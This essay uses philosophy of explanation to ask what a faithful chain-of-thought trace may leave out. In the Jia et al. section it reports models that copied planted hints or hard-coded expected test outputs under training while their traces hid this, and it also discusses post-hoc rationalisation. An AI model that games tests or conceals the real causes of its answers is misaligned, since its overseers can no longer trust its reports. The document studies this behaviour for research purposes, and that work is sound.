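# What a faithful reasoning trace may leave out: difference-making, proportionality and levels of detail

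## What a reasoning trace is and why it always leaves something out

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before it gives its answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm may first write that it needs the third side, then use Pythagoras' theorem to find that this side is 13 cm, then add the three lengths, and then answer 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, and the text also reads like an account of how the model reached it.

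Many people treat a reasoning trace as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and used GPT-4o to sort them by what they claim for it. Roughly 22 per cent based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace reflects the model's internal computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40 per cent.

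Whether that trust is sound depends partly on what a trace must contain to deserve it, and no trace can contain everything. Philosophers of science have long faced the same problem with explanations in general, since any event has more causes than anyone could list. A common answer is that an explanation should cite the difference-makers, the factors the event depended on, and may omit the rest. But "depended" has several rival definitions, and they allow a language model's trace to omit different things.

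### How much a trace could report

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives an average of three quarters of a word per token for OpenAI's models. To produce one token, the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and runs them through a stack of layers. The layers multiply these numbers by parameters, which are values fixed during training, and add up the products. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates its reasoning trace this way, and then its answer.

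In a forward pass, each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter ("active" because some models use only part of their parameters for any one token). *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses 100 billion active parameters as a conservative figure, which gives 200 billion operations per token. Reading them aloud at one per second would take more than 6,000 years. An average reply in late 2025 was about 600 tokens long, according to usage data the paper cites, and at that rate would take about 120 trillion operations. The formula leaves out certain products inside the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another.

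By comparison, a written token chosen from 150,000 possibilities carries only about 17 bits, as *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) notes. If a model recorded the operations behind a single token at one bit each, which is less than it takes to write down almost any number, the record would fill about 12 billion tokens. Producing each of those tokens would take another 200 billion operations, all of them unrecorded. A separate machine could in principle keep a full log, but the model's own trace can never record all the computation that produces it.

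*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares the capacity of a token with that of the hidden state, the list of numbers a model passes between layers. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each holds about 41,000 bits, some 2,700 times the survey's figure for a token. This ratio measures storage, and a network need not use every bit of its hidden state, so it probably overstates how much useful information is lost when reasoning is put into words. Some information is still clearly lost, and *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes putting reasoning into words as lossy compression, meaning that the original can't be fully recovered.

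A reasoning trace also leaves things out because text is sequential, while a network does many things at once. Barez and colleagues describe how a model dividing 24 by 3 may recognise a memorised fact, place it in the multiplication table for 8 and compute the quotient, all in parallel. A sequential account comfortably fits at most one of these routes. Barez and colleagues are severe critics of reasoning traces, but they accept that a trace need not put every internal computation into words to count as faithful.

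But limited space does not excuse any particular omission. "A note in the prompt gave me the answer" takes about ten tokens, so a model that leaves it out has not run out of space. If the omission is permissible, there must be another reason.

### A cause of the answer and a report on its causes

A trace is a cause of the answer, because the model computes each later token from text that includes the trace. In the triangle problem, once the model has written "13 cm", that figure is part of the input to the forward passes that produce the final sum. The trace also appears to be a report on what caused the answer.

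Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, represent the trace's causal role as a path from prompt to trace to answer. The prompt may also influence the answer directly, since the model can still read it when writing the answer. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the influence takes each path. Researchers can cut the trace short or delete a step and see whether the answer stays the same, or they can plant an error in the trace and see whether it carries through. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) treats the deletions as a test of whether the model needs its trace, and the planted errors as a test of whether a wrong trace constrains what follows.

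Neither result is easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which a model still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after experimenters had removed the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may still have used that step in the normal run, because networks often have backup routes, and one of them may take over only when the usual route is gone. An edited trace may also be a text that the model would never have written, in which case the model's behaviour afterwards shows little about the ordinary case.

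Whether a reasoning trace affects a model's answer is a separate question from whether it accurately reports how the model reached that answer. A model might settle on an answer in its first forward pass and then write a correct account of why, which would have no effect on the answer. The more worrying case is what *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls post-hoc rationalisation, where the model produces plausible reasoning after the answer is already fixed. Conversely, every step in a trace may influence the answer while the trace omits a stronger influence. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish a causal trace, whose steps measurably affect the answer, from a faithful one, which must also describe all the important pathways.

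### The sum example

An invented model illustrates these distinctions. It is asked, "Is 36 + 59 at least 80?" Two separate paths inside the model work on the sum. One computes the band of ten containing the total, here 90 to 99, and the other computes the final digit, here 5. The model answers yes if the band is 80 to 89 or higher. It also answers yes, whatever the band, if a note in the prompt gives "yes" as the answer key. If the question is instead "What is 36 + 59?", the model combines the band and digit into 95. Before each answer, it writes a short trace. The trace has no effect on the answer here, so it can be judged only by how well it reports the computation.

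No real network is this tidy, but the separate paths somewhat resemble what researchers have traced in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

For the yes-or-no question with no note in the prompt, one possible trace is "The total is in the nineties, so it is at least 80." Another is "6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1; that gives 95, so yes." Most readers would find the second at least as convincing, since they learned to add that way at school, but it is false because nothing in this model carries a 1. A trace is plausible if it looks like good reasoning to a reader, and faithful if it correctly reports how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a similar definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Readers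 can judge plausibility from the text alone, but they need evidence about the model to judge faithfulness.

The trace about the nineties is true, but it leaves out the final digit, which the model did compute. This is an omission, meaning a cause left unstated. The story about carrying is a misstatement, meaning a false claim about the causes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training* prompts the model to write nothing that does not represent its true reasoning and to leave out nothing causally important. Only the instruction about omissions needs a qualifier like "important", because some omissions are unavoidable, while any false statement about the causes is a fault. A trace is therefore complete if it states everything it ought to, and the difficulty is deciding what it ought to state.

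The border between the two faults is not perfectly sharp. Suppose the prompt contains the note, the sum is 36 + 39 = 75, and the model answers yes only because of the note. The trace "I worked out the total and compared it with 80; the answer is yes" has no false clause, since the model did compute the band and check it, but readers will conclude that the comparison determined the answer.

A trace can leave out three kinds of things. The first is low-level operations, such as computing the digit or, further down, the individual multiplications. The second is background facts, such as that the numerals are in base ten, that "at least" does not mean "at most", and that the computer had power. The third is considerations that swayed the answer, such as the note. A single rule is unlikely to suit all three. Hardly anyone wants the multiplications, while most people would want to hear about the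 note. The background facts are awkward because the answer depends on them (if "at least" had meant "at most", the model should have answered no), yet a trace that listed them would be absurd.

### Relevant to what?

The usual way to test whether an outcome depends on a factor is an intervention, which changes that factor alone to see whether the outcome changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* adds that the change must affect the outcome only through that factor. Swapping the 59 in the prompt for 48 would be a poor intervention on the digit, because it also changes the band. A proper one overwrites the digit path's result with a 7 inside the model and leaves the band unchanged. The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a charged wire. Repainting the wire doesn't change the field, so an explanation of the field should omit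 the colour as irrelevant.

Interventions on the invented model, with no note in the prompt, give these answers:

| Intervention | "Is 36 + 59 at least 80?" | "What is 36 + 59?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 95 |
| Digit set to 7 | yes | 97 |
| Band set to 80–89 | yes | 85 |
| Band set to 70–79 | no | 75 |

The digit makes no difference to the "yes", because the model would give that answer whichever digit from 0 to 9 it computed. For the other question, the digit determines whether the model answers 95 or 97. In both cases, the same path computes the same 5 from the same two numbers. So we can't tell whether the digit is relevant, even by examining the whole network, until we settle which fact we want to explain.

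Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum. It includes a contrast, the alternative that might have held instead, and changing the contrast can change what is relevant even when the answer stays the same. If the explanandum is "95 rather than 94", the digit explains it and the band does not, because changing the band alone would not turn 95 into 94. If it is "95 rather than 85", only the band matters. If it is "95 rather than any other number", a trace needs both. The encyclopedia gives the more familiar example of a shattered window. Many details of the impact affect exactly how the glass breaks, but they are irrelevant to the explanation if the only thing to explain is that it broke.

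The note complicates the test because, when the prompt includes it and the sum is 95, the note and the band are each enough to produce a yes. The answer stays yes if we delete the note, or if we keep the note and set the band to 70–79. Someone who changed one factor at a time would find that neither made a difference and might let the trace omit both, which would leave the answer unexplained. Any workable definition of a difference-maker has to handle cases like this.

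There are five competing positions on what a trace may leave out. On the most demanding, a trace must disclose every important cause of the answer, or "all critical causal aspects" in Barez and colleagues' words. Under proportionality, an idea from the philosophers Stephen Yablo and James Woodward, a trace should describe causes in as much detail as the answer depends on and no more. Michael Strevens's kairetic account starts from the full causal story and removes or weakens whatever is not needed to causally entail the outcome, as long as the remaining description does not lump unlike processes together. The causal abstraction view treats a trace as a simplified causal model of the network, which may omit any detail as long as the model and the network still match under corresponding interventions. On the last position, no single level of detail is right in itself, and the appropriate level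 depends on the reader's purposes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about explanations of neural networks in general.

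## The view that a trace must disclose every important cause

Full disclosure is the most demanding of the five positions. The best argument for it is that the reader can usually see only the trace and the answer, not what happens inside the network. To judge that an omission was harmless, the reader would need to know what the model left out and how much it mattered, which is what the trace was supposed to show. A model that skips a tedious step can write exactly the same text as one that skips the real reason for its answer.

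Barez and colleagues describe one such failure, which they call a latent shortcut, where the model reaches its answer through something like a memorised pattern while the trace shows an ordinary derivation. They hold that only methods that look inside the network can detect it, because the text may be coherent and consistent throughout. They also imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust the trace will look for the wrong fault.

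Readers also can't rely on noticing when a trace omits a cause. Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, asked 50 people to rate explanations of made-up events, such as a fictional factory device narrowing an aperture, from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). Explanations in which A caused B and B caused C scored 3.26 on average, while those in which A and B each caused C separately scored 2.83. The gap is small, but it is a concern for anyone who wants honest traces. If a note in the prompt and the model's own calculation both led to the answer, a trace that reported both might seem less complete than one that left out the note and presented a single causal chain.

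### The four conditions

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a trace to count as a faithful explanation. Causal relevance means the steps matter to the answer. If replacing a step with its logical negation would leave the answer unchanged, the step is irrelevant and should be left out. Causal dependence means the answer rests on the stated reasoning and not on an ulterior motive. In their example, someone adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle problem, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. Completeness means the trace discloses all critical causal aspects of the answer. Soundness means the reasoning meets appropriate standards, such as logical correctness or, in a legal case, conformity with the law.

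Completeness is the condition that determines what a trace may leave out. Relevance and dependence concern the trace as a cause of the answer. The model in the sum example answers without using its trace, so even an accurate trace would fail both. Soundness is an odd requirement for a report. A model that answers yes only because of an instruction in a note has reasoned badly, and an accurate trace should show that. Barez and colleagues partly accept this, writing that soundness is not a strict requirement, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

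The requirement therefore depends heavily on what "critical" means. In July 2025, Barez and colleagues asked for "all the relevant causal aspects"; in a later version of their paper, they used "critical" instead and also referred to "causally important" factors. They give no threshold for any of these terms. They say that a trace need not list every computation, but when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers partly with something like a lookup table and then describes only the schoolbook method, they count its explanation as incomplete. So the cut-off seems to lie somewhere between single operations and whole methods.

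They also say why completeness matters, which is that people may rely on a complete trace "to understand or to predict the model's behaviour". On that reading, a cause is critical if leaving it out would lead the reader to predict wrongly, so which causes are critical depends on what the reader wants to predict. Knowing about the lookup table doesn't help in predicting the answer to 36 + 59, though it might help a great deal in predicting which unusual sums the model will get wrong.

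### Completeness as a flow of information

Jia and colleagues picture a path from the prompt (P) to the trace (C) to the answer (A). They require information about the answer to pass through the trace, and they divide this requirement into three properties that researchers can try to measure: sufficiency, completeness and necessity.

A trace is sufficient if someone who read only the trace would have little doubt about the model's answer. The entropy H(A | C) measures this doubt, where A is the answer and C is the trace. It is zero bits when the trace leaves only one possible answer, and one bit when yes and no remain equally likely.

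A trace is complete if the prompt tells someone who has read the trace nothing more about the answer. The measure here is the conditional mutual information, which is the amount of remaining doubt that reading the prompt would remove:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

Suppose the model in the sum example writes only "The total is in the seventies", then answers yes if the prompt contained the note and no if it didn't. If half the prompts that lead to this trace contain the note, the trace leaves one bit of uncertainty about the answer, which the prompt removes. The conditional mutual information between the prompt and the answer, given the trace, is therefore one bit, so the trace is incomplete.

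A trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer, which only an intervention can establish.

The missing bit in the example affected the answer, so the model must have taken it from the prompt by a route that the trace doesn't show. Someone monitoring the model by reading this trace would expect it to answer no, but it answers yes. Jia and colleagues want people to be able to monitor models this way, so they count any such shortcut as a failure, however sensible the trace looks.

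The definition covers innocuous information too. If the questions have different thresholds, the trace "The total is 95" is also incomplete, because the reader needs the prompt to learn that the threshold was 80 and not 100. To meet the definition fully, a trace would have to restate every part of the question that affected the answer.

Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate model and measuring how uncertain that model is about the answer. For the other two properties, they mainly use gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to a small change at each token, and compare the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the trace's share. They describe these measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

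They checked the measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using hard science questions with hints added. They kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and four other language models judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's traces acknowledged it 89.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's 54.3 per cent. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but another measure of necessity, which compares the model's answers with and without access to the trace, ranked DeepSeek higher. This is fairly weak validation, since a measure that ranked at random would put two models in the right order half the time.

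Their training experiments are more informative. They trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a Stanford professor's guess at the answer, which was right three times in four. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, made the model follow wrong guesses more and more often, but its traces seldom mentioned them. In another task, Gemma models repaired faulty code and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They learned to hard-code the expected outputs, which passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 per cent of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, their traces almost never disclosed the hard-coding.

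Jia and colleagues then tried several changes to the training. In the most stable one, only the trace's tokens contributed directly to each update of the model's parameters. Models trained this way disclosed their hard-coding much more often, but they kept hard-coding. The researchers also used this method to train a Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then inserted wrong hints after training. The model followed the hints about as often as a normally trained one did, but when it did follow one, its trace reflected the hint at least implicitly around 90 per cent of the time.

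A trace can do well on sufficiency and completeness and still omit causes. Jia and colleagues call their three properties logically independent, but the equation above shows that the prompt can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than the trace leaves. A trace that settles the answer is therefore automatically complete, and a model can settle the answer just by stating it at the end of the trace. In each row below, the model from the sum example answers yes when asked whether the total is at least 80.

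| Sum and prompt | Trace | Does the trace settle the answer? | Does it give what produced the "yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59, no note | "The total is in the nineties, so it is at least 80." | yes | yes |
| 36 + 59, no note | "6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1; that gives 95, so yes." | yes | no, the model never carries |
| 36 + 59, with note | "The total is in the nineties, so it is at least 80." | yes | in part, as the note was also enough |
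| 36 + 39, with note | "I worked out the total and compared it with 80; the answer is yes." | yes | no, the note did it |
| 36 + 39, with note | "The total is in the seventies." | no | no, the note did it |

Only the last trace fails the formal definition of completeness. All five fail necessity because this model ignores its trace, so necessity doesn't help to sort the others. The arithmetic experiment has a related weakness, because Jia and colleagues counted a trace as mentioning the professor's guess if it contained the number, whether or not it gave the number's source. Full disclosure as Barez and colleagues state it is stricter, requiring the trace to identify the causes and describe correctly how they led to the answer.

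### Whether more detail is always better

Some philosophers have argued that detail never makes an explanation worse. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, described an ideal text for explaining a chance event. It contains the relevant laws, their derivation from deeper theory, the particular circumstances, and the probability that the laws and circumstances gave to the event. Hardly anyone writes out such a text. An ordinary explanation works by reducing the listener's uncertainty about what the text contains. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" conveys one central feature of the text but omits how uranium decays and how the counter works. Railton places explanations on a continuum according to how much of the ideal text they convey.

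His ideal text also includes factors that worked against the outcome. He imagines that someone sprays a milkweed plant with a herbicide that cuts its chance of surviving the day from 0.9999 to 0.05, and the plant survives. The spraying belongs in the explanation, although it made survival less likely. The same point applies to language models, because they usually pick their tokens by chance too. If a note with an argument for "no" makes a model less likely to answer "yes", and the model still answers "yes", a full account of the answer would still include the note.

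Elliott Sober defended a similar view in 1999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that adding lower-level detail never harms an explanation, and that at worst it explains "too much". He added that the lower-level processes are what actually produce the effect, and that physics is causally complete in a way other sciences are not. The encyclopedia objects using his own example of smoking and lung cancer. Any single carcinogen in smoke accounts for only some of the cases, whereas smoking accounts for most of them. This is a good reason not to replace "smoking" with the name of a chemical, but a weaker reason to leave the chemical out altogether.

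In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley explains why leaving out detail can nevertheless look like an improvement. He divides an explanation into a base, which states what happened, and a link, a conditional connecting it to the outcome. Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The base should include Bob, because "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed". The link should leave him out, because "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" covers more cases than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed" and is therefore more informative. Bradley argues that both choices improve the explanation by giving more information.

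His division suits reasoning traces well. A trace for the sum example could give "the total is in the nineties and ends in 5" as its base and "any total of 80 or more gets a yes" as its link. The reader would then learn both what the model computed and which part of it mattered.

Bradley imagines an unusually curious Ancient Greek who asks why Socrates died and hears that he drank poison. She asks which poison, then how hemlock kills, then how its active ingredient paralyses muscles, and so on down to fundamental physics. Each answer improves the explanation. Bradley holds that even the fact that Socrates held the cup in his left hand adds something, because someone who believed that a god gives the antidote to everyone who drinks with the right hand would need to know it. For any detail, there is some set of background beliefs that would make a person need it to understand why something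 happened.

These arguments do not show that a trace must disclose every important cause. Railton deliberately draws no line between explanation and non-explanation, so we can use his continuum to rank two traces but not to show that either is unacceptable. Bradley allows that extra information can make an explanation objectively better but less useful. Even if every added detail is an improvement, it does not follow that every omission is a fault. A better reason for a duty to disclose is that readers cannot tell harmless omissions from harmful ones.

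### Where the list would stop

If a trace had to state every factor whose variation would change something about the outcome, it would have to include almost every multiplication a real network uses, because a slight change to any of these would slightly shift the probability of "yes". It might then also have to include the physics of the chip. Carl Hempel, whom Korman and Khemlani quote, thought the notion of a complete explanation "self-defeating", because any event has infinitely many aspects.

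Philosophers who explain things by their mechanisms have faced this regress. Carl Craver criticised the Hodgkin–Huxley model of how nerve cells fire as a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. But if the molecules belong in the explanation, it is hard to see why the quantum-level behaviour of their atoms does not, since variations there also affect how the cell behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas, where mechanists want a molecular account to count as better than one in terms of pressure and temperature, without having to add the exact forces between the molecules.

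Craver does not accept the slogan that more detail is always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that he considers an ideally complete explanation unwieldy and allows omissions for practical reasons. In 2020, he and David Kaplan tried to limit the detail required by treating what is to be explained as a contrast, such as a cell firing rather than staying at rest. A complete explanation then needs only the details relevant to that contrast, so it can omit factors that merely alter the exact shape of the electrical pulse.

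Part of this carries over to traces. If what needs explaining is why the answer was yes rather than no, tiny shifts in probability that leave the answer at yes no longer matter. In the sum example without the note, the final digit no longer matters either. The multiplications that produced the band are harder to exclude, because sufficiently different results would have made the band 70–79 and the answer no. A trace could leave them out because, once the band is fixed, it makes no difference which multiplications led to it, but that reason comes from proportionality's stopping rule, not from the choice of contrast. Biologists can often stop at the molecular level because their field treats it as the natural place to stop, but there is no agreed equivalent for neural networks.

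Full disclosure does better when several causes compete. If the prompt contains the note and the total is 95, removing one cause at a time misses both, but a rule requiring every important cause to be disclosed means the model must report both. If the prompt contains the note and the total is 75, the trace must report the note. It need not mention the total, which contributed nothing to the yes, although a reader checking the answer would want to know that the model had worked out a total below 80 and answered yes anyway.

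## Proportionality: citing causes at the level of detail the answer depends on

A pigeon has learned to peck at red targets of any shade and at no other colour. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Because the target was scarlet" and "because the target was red" both seem true, but most people think "red" explains the peck better. The exact shade is unnecessary detail, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. "Because the target was coloured" would leave out too much, since the pigeon ignores blue. Stephen Yablo introduced the example in 1992. In his terms, being red is proportional to the peck, and being scarlet or being coloured is not.

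In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect if nothing less would have produced the effect and nothing more was needed. He makes this precise with the idea of screening off. A candidate cause x screens off another candidate y from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. Being red screens off being scarlet, because the pigeon would still have pecked at a red target of another shade.

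The principle is then that c causes e only if no part of c screens c off from e, and c screens off everything that it is part of. A part here is logically weaker than the whole. Being scarlet is being red and something more, so being red is part of being scarlet, just as driving home is part of speeding home. Being red meets both conditions. Being scarlet fails the first because being red screens it off. Being coloured fails the second because it is part of being red but doesn't screen it off, since the pigeon would not have pecked had the target been coloured without being red.

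Read strictly, the words "c causes e only if" make proportionality a condition on causation, which implies that the target's being scarlet did not cause the peck at all. But Yablo also writes that we want causes to be proportional "as far as possible" and calls some candidates more proportional than others, which suggests a matter of degree. Woodward (2018) points out in *Explanatory autonomy* that Yablo's 1992 paper did not make proportionality necessary for a causal claim to be true. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober read him as holding that stronger view, and Christian List and Peter Menzies defend it. If only proportional causes are causes, a reasoning trace that gives "the total is 95" as the reason for a yes contains a false statement, but if proportionality only ranks explanations, the trace is true and a more proportional explanation would be better.

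### Superproportionality

Yablo developed the principle to solve a problem about the mind. If someone's brain state is enough to make her wince, her pain may seem to play no part in causing the wince. Yablo replies that she would still have winced if a different brain state had underlain the same pain. To that extent, the pain screens off the brain state and is the better candidate for the cause.

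This defence seems to exclude too much. Suppose someone wants water and reaches for a glass. Many philosophers hold that what a desire is about depends partly on the person's surroundings, so her exact double, on a planet with a similar but different liquid, would want that liquid instead. The double would reach out in just the same way. An inner state that the two share therefore seems to screen off the desire for water, so the principle used to defend pain as a cause now threatens to rule out the desire as one.

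Yablo answers that his principle compares a cause only with its parts and with anything it is part of, and that a desire need not have this inner state as a part. The objection relies on a much stronger condition, which he calls superproportionality. This condition requires that the cause screen off every other candidate of any kind, and that no other candidate screen off the cause.

He rejects superproportionality because hardly any cause would meet it. A cause that works through an intermediate step would fail, since once the step has occurred it no longer matters whether the earlier cause did. He also offers some admittedly crude statistics. If each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, a candidate has a one in four chance of surviving against a single rival. With n candidates, he puts the chance that none survives at

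(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

which is 56 per cent for two candidates, 82 per cent for three and 98 per cent for five. The formula treats the candidates' fates as independent, although no two of them can survive together. Correcting for this lowers the figure for two candidates to 50 per cent but hardly changes the others.

Superproportionality would also limit a reasoning trace to its last step. In the sum example, the model computes the band, checks it against 80 and answers. If we fix the result of the check at "passed", changing the band no longer changes the answer, so the band would not count as a cause. The trace could include only "The check came out positive, so yes." Yablo's own principle avoids this because the result of the check is a later event, not a part of the band.

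### Woodward's version

For Woodward, X causes Y, in given background circumstances, if some intervention that changed X from one value to another would also change the value of Y. The target's scarlet colour meets this condition, because painting the target blue would stop the pigeon from pecking. So Woodward accepts that the scarlet colour caused the peck, and uses proportionality to rank true causal claims by how well they explain.

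The ranking depends on what Woodward calls w-questions, which ask what would have happened if things had been different. Citing "scarlet" leaves open what the pigeon would have done with a crimson target, and citing "red" settles it. Woodward distinguishes falsity, where an explanation claims a dependence that does not exist, from omission, where it fails to convey one that does. These correspond closely to misstatement and omission in a trace. He counts the scarlet explanation as an omission, so an explanation can leave something out by being too specific.

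Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, criticizes the scarlet explanation more strongly. He thinks it naturally means "scarlet rather than not scarlet", which falsely implies that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson target. The trace "The total is 95, so yes" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean only that some other totals would have produced a no, which is true, or that any other total would have, which is false.

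Woodward adds that an explanation must display the answers to w-questions, not just allow someone to derive them in principle. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman remarked that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. A complete log of a network's operations would leave its readers in a similar position. They could in principle derive everything the answer depended on, but the log would not show them that a total of 79 would have changed the answer and a total of 81 would not.

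According to Woodward's 2010 statement of proportionality, an explanation should (a) convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and (b) convey only such information, so that it never distinguishes between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. Shapiro and Sober found a counterexample to this kind of requirement, and Woodward accepts it. Suppose Y depends on X by a formula that gives Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. If X is in fact 3, it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6, or to consider the explanation worse because X = 22 would also have produced Y = 6.

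His revised version therefore drops clause (b). Among causal claims that pass the minimal test, we should, other things being equal, prefer the one that shows more fully how the effect depends on its causes. "Red" is still preferable to "scarlet". But someone could list every shade, say whether the pigeon pecks at each, and add that the target was scarlet. That explanation shows the same dependence at greater length, and Woodward faults it only for being uneconomical. Blanchard isn't convinced that Shapiro and Sober's example requires this concession, and he still leans towards ranking "red" above the long list.

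Woodward's revision of Yablo's proportionality principle matters a good deal for traces. Yablo requires a cause to have enough detail and no more than enough. Woodward requires only that it have enough, so extra detail is allowed.

### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward explains why a coarse description can replace a fine one with the help of a further idea, conditional irrelevance. Let E be the explanandum, Y the detailed factors and X a coarser factor. Then Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if:

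- some intervention on X would change E;
- some intervention on Y would change E;
- once an intervention has fixed the value of X, no further change to Y that is consistent with that value would change E.

This has a simple form when the outcome is not a matter of chance and the detailed state settles the coarse one. Write g(y) for the coarse value that goes with the detailed state y, and E(y) for the outcome. The third condition then says that, for any two detailed states y and y′,

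if g(y) = g(y′), then E(y) = E(y′).

In words, any two detailed states that the coarse description treats alike lead to the same outcome.

Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, illustrates this with a gas. A full description gives the position and momentum of every molecule, which takes more than 10²⁴ numbers. But once we know the temperature and the other large-scale properties, the molecular details make no further difference to the pressure, except in some extremely rare arrangements. This is true for only some of the things we might want to explain. To explain the gas's specific heat, the amount of heat needed to warm it by one degree, we need quantum mechanics.

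Conditional irrelevance is demanding because it must hold for every detailed state. If the pigeon pecked at scarlet and crimson but ignored maroon, the shade would still matter even when the color is known to be red. Woodward expects few real cases to meet the condition perfectly, so he allows weaker versions, in which the exceptions are rare or unlikely to come up, or the coarse factor accounts for most of the variation in the outcome. He doesn't specify how rare the exceptions must be.

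The definition also needs a restriction before we can apply it to traces, because it currently allows X to be a later step in the process. Once we fix the result of the check in the sum example, the band becomes conditionally irrelevant, so a trace could again report the check and nothing before it. Woodward's examples avoid this problem because the coarse factor summarises the detailed one, as temperature summarises the motion of molecules, and he introduces the idea in terms of such summaries. A rule for traces should explicitly allow a cause to be replaced with a coarser description of that cause, but not with one of its effects.

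### The sum example without a note

Suppose the prompt asks "Is 36 + 59 at least 80?" and contains no note. The total the model computes (the band and the digit together) matters, because changing it from 95 to 75 would change the answer to no. But as long as the total is at least 80, it makes no difference whether it is 95, 88 or 80. "The total is at least 80" is therefore proportional to the yes, and the exact total is conditionally irrelevant. Even "the total is in the nineties" is more specific than the answer requires.

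The final digit matters even less, since changing it alone never changes the answer. It does not meet Woodward's definition of conditional irrelevance, which requires the omitted factor to make a difference on its own. He mentions that one could drop this requirement, and the digit would then count as conditionally irrelevant too. The trace may leave the digit out under either definition.

If the threshold were 85 and the model used the ones digit to settle totals in the eighties, that digit would decide the answer for a total of 87. A trace containing only "the total is in the eighties" would then leave out something the answer depended on. For a total of 95, "the total is in the nineties" would still be enough. Whether the model has to report the digit therefore depends on the sum.

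If the question is "What is 36 + 59?" and the explanandum is "95 rather than any other number", most of the verdicts change:

| Description of the cause | "Is 36 + 59 at least 80?" | "What is 36 + 59?" |
|---|---|---|
| The total is at least 80 | proportional | leaves out too much |
| The total is in the nineties | too specific | leaves out the digit |
| The total is 95 | too specific | proportional |
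| The total ends in 5 | irrelevant | relevant, but leaves out the band |

Calling a trace "too specific" is a mild criticism if we accept Woodward's revision. The trace "The total is 95, which is at least 80, so yes" gives more detail than the answer depended on, but it also shows which feature of 95 mattered. The clause "which is at least 80" serves the same purpose as the long list of shades. "The total is 95, so yes" omits the threshold, though a reader who has just seen the question will probably fill it in.

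By the same test, a trace can leave out the multiplications, provided it includes a correct statement that the model used the two numbers to work out that the total was at least 80. But a reader would not learn from such a trace how that step works or when it would fail.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, separates this sort of detail from the shade of a target. Her example is a car that speeds up when the driver presses the pedal. One explanation treats the engine as a black box, and another describes its parts and how they interact. The more detailed one lets us answer more questions, such as what would happen if the connection between pedal and speed broke down. She argues that proportionality compares coarser and finer descriptions of the same cause, and doesn't straightforwardly apply to whether to open a black box. So proportionality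 doesn't settle whether a trace must describe the model's method of addition.

### Too much detail, or a catch-all cause

Franklin-Hall's main objection is that proportionality can't find the right level even for the pigeon. She takes Woodward's 2010 version to require that each state of the cause go with its own state of the effect. If the cause variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so "scarlet rather than cyan" satisfies the requirement as fully as "red rather than not red".

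The same trick works for any event that has causes. You can describe the actual cause in as much detail as you like, then pair it with an equally detailed alternative that would have changed the outcome. For example, a trace could include the statement that the answer was yes because the total was 95 rather than 62. This is true, and the two totals match the two answers, but a reader couldn't tell from it where the threshold was.

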